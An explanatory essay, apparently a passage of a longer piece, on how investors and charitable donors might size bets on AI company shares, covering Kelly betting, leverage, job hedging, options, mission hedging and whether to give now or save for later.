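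Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, instead asked how a gambler with useful tips could make money grow fastest over many bets. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, growth is fastest when the gambler stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money each time. With a 60% chance of winning, that is 20%, and the gambler's money typically grows by 2% a bet. A gambler who stakes half each time has a higher average gain, 10% a bet, but typically loses about 3% a bet. One who stakes everything has the highest average gain but goes broke at the first loss.

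Maximising long-run growth gives the same answer as a γ of 1. Suppose the investor in the example played ten rounds, and the three outcomes occurred exactly as often as their probabilities imply: two early arrivals, five periods of slow progress and three busts. The AI basket would turn $1 into $1.60, and the fund would turn it into $4.84. The AI basket's average result over ten rounds is $75, but nearly all of that comes from a few extremely lucky runs.

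This argument is weaker for transformative AI than for a gambler, because transformative AI will arrive at most once and an investor can't repeat the bet over ten rounds. The case for caution then depends on how much the investor would mind losing 70% of their money. Kelly also showed that at fair odds, the fastest possible growth rate equals the amount of information in the gambler's tips, so an investor with little information beyond what market prices already reflect has good reason to bet little.

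### How much depends on the probabilities

If the chances of early arrival, slow progress and bust are 40%, 40% and 20%, the best AI share is about 86% instead of 22%. The table shows what several mixes would be worth under each set of chances, with a γ of 1:

| Share in AI basket | Money left after a bust | Certainty equivalent, 20% chance of early arrival | Certainty equivalent, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
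| 0% | $0.75 | $1.17 | $1.28 |
| 22% | $0.65 | $1.18 | $1.40 |
| 56% | $0.50 | $1.16 | $1.50 |
| 86% | $0.36 | $1.09 | $1.53 |
| 100% | $0.30 | $1.05 | $1.52 |

Nobody knows the chance of early arrival well enough to choose between 20% and 40%, and forecasts by LEAP's experts and Metaculus's users differ by much more than that. An investor who finds both sets of chances equally plausible can average them, which gives a best share of about 56%. Whichever set is right, holding that share costs at most three cents per dollar compared with the best one. Holding 86% when 22% was best costs nine cents, and the opposite mistake costs 13.

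The best share to hold in the AI basket depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. If the basket tripled instead of quadrupling in early arrival, the best share at the original probabilities would fall from 22% to zero. An investor who is right about the date can therefore still hold too much by overestimating the payoff.

### Borrowing and ruin

An investor who borrows $1 for every $1 of their own and puts both in the AI basket ends up with $7.00 if AI arrives early and $1.60 if progress is slow, ignoring interest. The average is $2.08, the highest so far. In a bust, the basket is worth 60 cents and the investor owes $1, so they lose everything and still owe 40 cents. In this example, anyone who borrows more than 43 cents per dollar of their own goes broke in a bust.

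Even a temporary fall can ruin an investor who has borrowed to buy shares. With twofold leverage, a 50% fall wipes out the investor's own money, and the lender will usually sell the shares before that. Anyone whose lender had sold their SanDisk shares at the bottom missed the recovery after July 2026. The Evidence-Based Investor pointed out that Situational Awareness's strategy ended for reasons other than its founder being wrong about AI.

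Borrowing to buy a diversified fund is safer than borrowing to buy AI shares. According to *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset*, an individual share has, on average, the same expected return as the whole market but two to three times the risk. An investor willing to take that much risk could instead borrow to buy the market and expect two to three times the return.

The comparison is fair if volatility is a good measure of risk, but it understates the danger of a crash. The 35% loss in Norway's "AI correction" scenario would wipe out an investor with three times leverage on the same portfolio.

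Most individual shares also do much worse than the average. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 US shares since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, the most common result was a total loss, and 4% of companies accounted for the entire net gain of the market. So even someone who is sure that AI companies as a group will do well has a strong reason to own many of them.

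### Jobs and savings

For most working people, future wages are worth more than their investments, and AI affects both. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) points out that the two risks may partly offset each other. It half-jokingly suggests buying a lot of Nvidia stock and, in case that investment fails, preparing for a consulting career unrelated to AI.

Whether they offset depends on the job. Suppose three people each have $100,000 in savings, a γ of 1 and the original chances, and will live on their savings and wages together:

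| Job | Wages in early arrival | Wages with slow progress | Wages in a bust | Best share of savings in AI basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 78% |
| AI may replace it | $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Nearly 100% |
| At an AI company | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 0% |

The person with the secure job can hold far more than 22% in AI shares because their wages act like a safe bond. The second person should hold even more, since the shares do best when that person's wages disappear. The third already has a large bet on AI and should avoid adding to it.

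In practice, many people hold concentrated positions. Lewars reports that when Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares in April 2026, buyers could not get as many as they wanted because staff chose to keep theirs. The decision has paid off so far, but those employees could have lost their jobs and their savings in the same month. Some of the concentration is involuntary, because companies restrict when staff can sell.

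The advice for the person whose job AI may replace is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Their wages could disappear years before AI shares pay off, forcing them to sell early. The gains may also go to companies they cannot invest in, which is why Chen treats listed AI shares as only a partial hedge. And a person with little savings cannot buy enough shares to replace a career's wages. If AI cost them $80,000 in wages and their $5,000 of shares quadrupled, the gain would cover only $15,000 of the loss.

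### Plenty and property

The calculations so far assume that a dollar will buy as much if transformative AI arrives early as in the other two cases, and that someone will honour the investor's claims. Both assumptions could be wrong.

If AI gave everyone most of what they wanted, an extra dollar would bring little benefit even to someone who had few of them. With a γ of 1 and the original chances, the best AI share depends on how useful money is in early arrival:

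| Usefulness of a dollar in early arrival, compared with the original example | Best AI share |
|---|---|
| Half | 0% |
| The same | 22% |
| Twice | 63% |

The best allocation to AI stocks falls to zero once abundance makes a dollar less than about two-thirds as useful. An investor who expects abundance therefore has less reason to own AI stocks, even if they are certain that the stocks will soar.

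Doubt about property rights has a similar effect. Suppose early arrival has a 50% chance of wiping out every financial claim, through human extinction or a government that stops enforcing ownership. The investor would lose everything in those futures with either the basket or the fund, so those futures don't affect the choice between them. Ignoring those futures halves the weight on early arrival and again reduces the best AI share to zero. A government might also seize only the AI companies, which would hurt the basket more than the fund.

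Money could instead become more useful if wages collapsed and people could buy land, medical care or computing power only with wealth they already had. A person who expects that has a reason to own more AI shares. The argument depends on how widely the gains from AI would spread, which the investor probably knows even less about than when transformative AI will arrive.

### Cash and taxes

A person who needs cash before transformative AI arrives may have to sell shares when prices are low. Suppose someone has $100,000 and must spend $40,000 of it in two years. They put everything in AI shares, the price halves, and they sell $40,000 of shares. The $10,000 they have left grows to $80,000 if the price later reaches four times its original level. If they had kept $40,000 in cash and invested only $60,000, they would have had $240,000.

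Taxes can make it expensive to diversify a concentrated position. At a 20% tax rate, an investor who paid 10 cents for each dollar of AI shares they now hold would owe 18 cents per dollar on selling them. If they will have to pay tax on the gain eventually, switching to the diversified fund is still slightly better in the original example, with a certainty equivalent of 92 cents after tax, against 87 cents for keeping the AI shares. If they can avoid the tax by waiting, keeping the shares is better, with a certainty equivalent of $1.05. US donors usually have less reason to wait, because they can give shares to a charity, which can sell them without paying the tax.

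### Choosing an instrument

The choice between a concentrated and a diversified bet on transformative AI matters most if the technology arrives later than the investor expected.

| Position | Cost of waiting | What goes wrong if the date slips |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Little, apart from the lost diversification | A crash or bankruptcy on the way, though the owner can wait |
| Long-dated call options | A large payment at the start | The options expire worthless |
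| Selling long-term bonds | The bonds' income, minus interest on the proceeds | Costs build up, and yields may fall |
| Borrowing at a fixed rate | Interest | The borrower must repay from ordinary income |
| Private stakes | Fees, and money the owner cannot get back | The company may run out of money or issue many new shares |

Call options offer leverage while limiting the buyer's loss to the price paid. But the longest ones traded on US exchanges last only about three years, and they are expensive for volatile shares. If a share costs $100 and has a volatility of 60%, the right to buy it for $200 in three years' time is worth about $24 under the standard pricing formula, assuming an interest rate of 4%. If the share reaches $400 by then, the option returns more than eight times its price, compared with four times for the share. If the share is still below $200 when the option expires and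 reaches $400 six months later, the option buyer loses the full $24.

Selling long-term bonds makes money if real interest rates rise, and Chow and colleagues' version of the trade has been profitable since 2023, but yields may fall even if AI succeeds. In a bust caused by weak demand for AI, investors would probably buy Treasuries, as they did in October 2026. Someone who owned AI shares and had sold bonds would then lose on both, so selling bonds adds to the bet on AI more than it diversifies it.

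A long fixed-rate mortgage is a similar bet on higher rates, and usually a safer one for a household. The lender cannot demand more collateral when yields fall, and the borrower keeps the old rate if yields rise. However, the borrower has to make the payments even if they lose their job to AI, and pays a higher rate than the government does.

Private stakes give investors access to companies that may gain most from AI, but owners may be unable to sell when they need to. This makes private stakes a poor choice if AI arrives late and the company runs short of cash, and possibly also if AI arrives very early, before the owner can sell. Situational Awareness tried and failed to sell part of its Anthropic stake when it most needed the cash.

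For most investors, ordinary shares bought without borrowing are the best of these positions, since they have no expiry date and nobody can force a sale. The exceptions are the few investors with good reason to believe in a particular date for transformative AI.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging may give a charitable foundation a further reason to own AI stocks. It means holding assets that pay most when the owner's cause most needs money. A foundation that funds AI safety research might need money most urgently if AI progresses quickly, when AI stocks should also do well. If its money did twice as much good in the early-arrival case, the best allocation to AI stocks in the example would be 63% instead of 22%.

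The main case against mission hedging with AI shares is that the foundation gives up too much return. Suppose it can borrow at 4% a year, and expects a diversified portfolio to return 7% a year with 10% volatility and AI shares to return 9% with 30% volatility. With three times leverage, the diversified portfolio has the same volatility as the AI shares and an expected return of 13%. After ten years, $1 would on average become $3.39 in the leveraged portfolio and $2.37 in AI shares. To make up for this, the AI shares would have to pay off when money was far more useful to the foundation.

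Semiconductor shares might not reliably hedge against faster AI progress. Between 2008 and 2021, their correlation with progress on AI benchmarks was only 0.17, almost the same as the S&P 500's 0.15. An airline can hedge against fuel prices much more reliably. If it spends $30 million on fuel and makes $5 million in profit, a 17% rise in fuel prices wipes out the profit, but the value of a fuel contract rises almost exactly with the price of fuel. If AI progresses 17% faster, a safety foundation's grants may become somewhat more useful, but no asset closely tracks that change.

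Supporters of mission hedging can reply that few foundations would borrow twice their own wealth, and that a crash like the one in Norway's stress test would ruin any that did. Without borrowing, the diversified portfolio returns 7%, less than the AI shares. The correlations also come from a period when AI was a small part of the chip business, whereas investors now respond to new models within days. But the July 2026 sell-off came while demand for AI kept growing, so the link between AI and share prices is still weak.

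On balance, the case against concentrating in AI shares is stronger for a foundation that can use moderate leverage, and fairly weak for one that cannot borrow. A foundation might also buy AI shares because it thinks other investors underestimate AI. That is an ordinary attempt to beat the market, and it makes sense only if the foundation judges AI more accurately than those investors do.

Owning AI shares may also distort a donor's judgement. When Amodei's call for a slowdown pushed down AI share prices in September 2026, a donor who wanted a slowdown and owned Nvidia shares would have lost money as their cause advanced. A mission hedger accepts this loss because slower progress makes the need for the money less urgent, but some donors might find reasons to oppose a slowdown.

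### Giving now or investing for later

Mission hedging helps only if the donor has time to spend the gains on something useful. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money should wait for the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think donors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times their investment. AI workers would also remove a current limit on charities' growth, the difficulty of hiring people. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

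Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors also hold AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of that year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1% of the total. If impact depends on a donor's share of funding, opportunities to do good would have to grow about fiftyfold to make waiting worthwhile.

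MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which distributes grants and would benefit from earlier giving, suggests 30–50%. Much of the disagreement is about whether donors can quickly learn to spend huge sums well. Manifund thinks new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill acknowledges that if good philanthropy depends on real-world experience that AI cannot speed up, the case for waiting may fail.

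The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted under the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that money spent later will achieve much less, because by then either humanity will have lost or safety work will have plenty of funding. One commenter attributes the disagreement to different goals. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so money spent late could still do a lot of good by improving them. A donor who cares mainly about preventing extinction has more reason to give early.

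### Donors who gain and lose together

The same crowding weakens mission hedging. *Against much financial risk tolerance* points out that when markets do unusually well, other funders also have more to spend, so doing additional good probably costs more. Lewars reports an early sign of this. The charity evaluator GiveWell used to fund only programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but it lowered the threshold to six times because it had more money available. This reduced the minimum good a grant must do per dollar by about a quarter.

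If many safety donors own AI shares, an extra dollar could be less useful after an early arrival of transformative AI than after a crash in AI shares, even though the cause would be more urgent in the first case. Mission hedging would then favour assets that hold their value when AI shares crash, rather than AI shares themselves. The argument is strongest for donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic, because Lewars thinks the largest funders of the charities these donors support very likely own the same shares.

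A crash would leave these charities short of money at the same time, and any donor who had diversified could keep the best of them running. Lewars, a professional adviser to donors, suggests that donors work out how much they can securely promise for two years, because giving a new project one large grant and then abandoning it can be worse than giving it nothing. But if AI shares keep rising, donors who diversified will give away less in total than if they had kept the shares.
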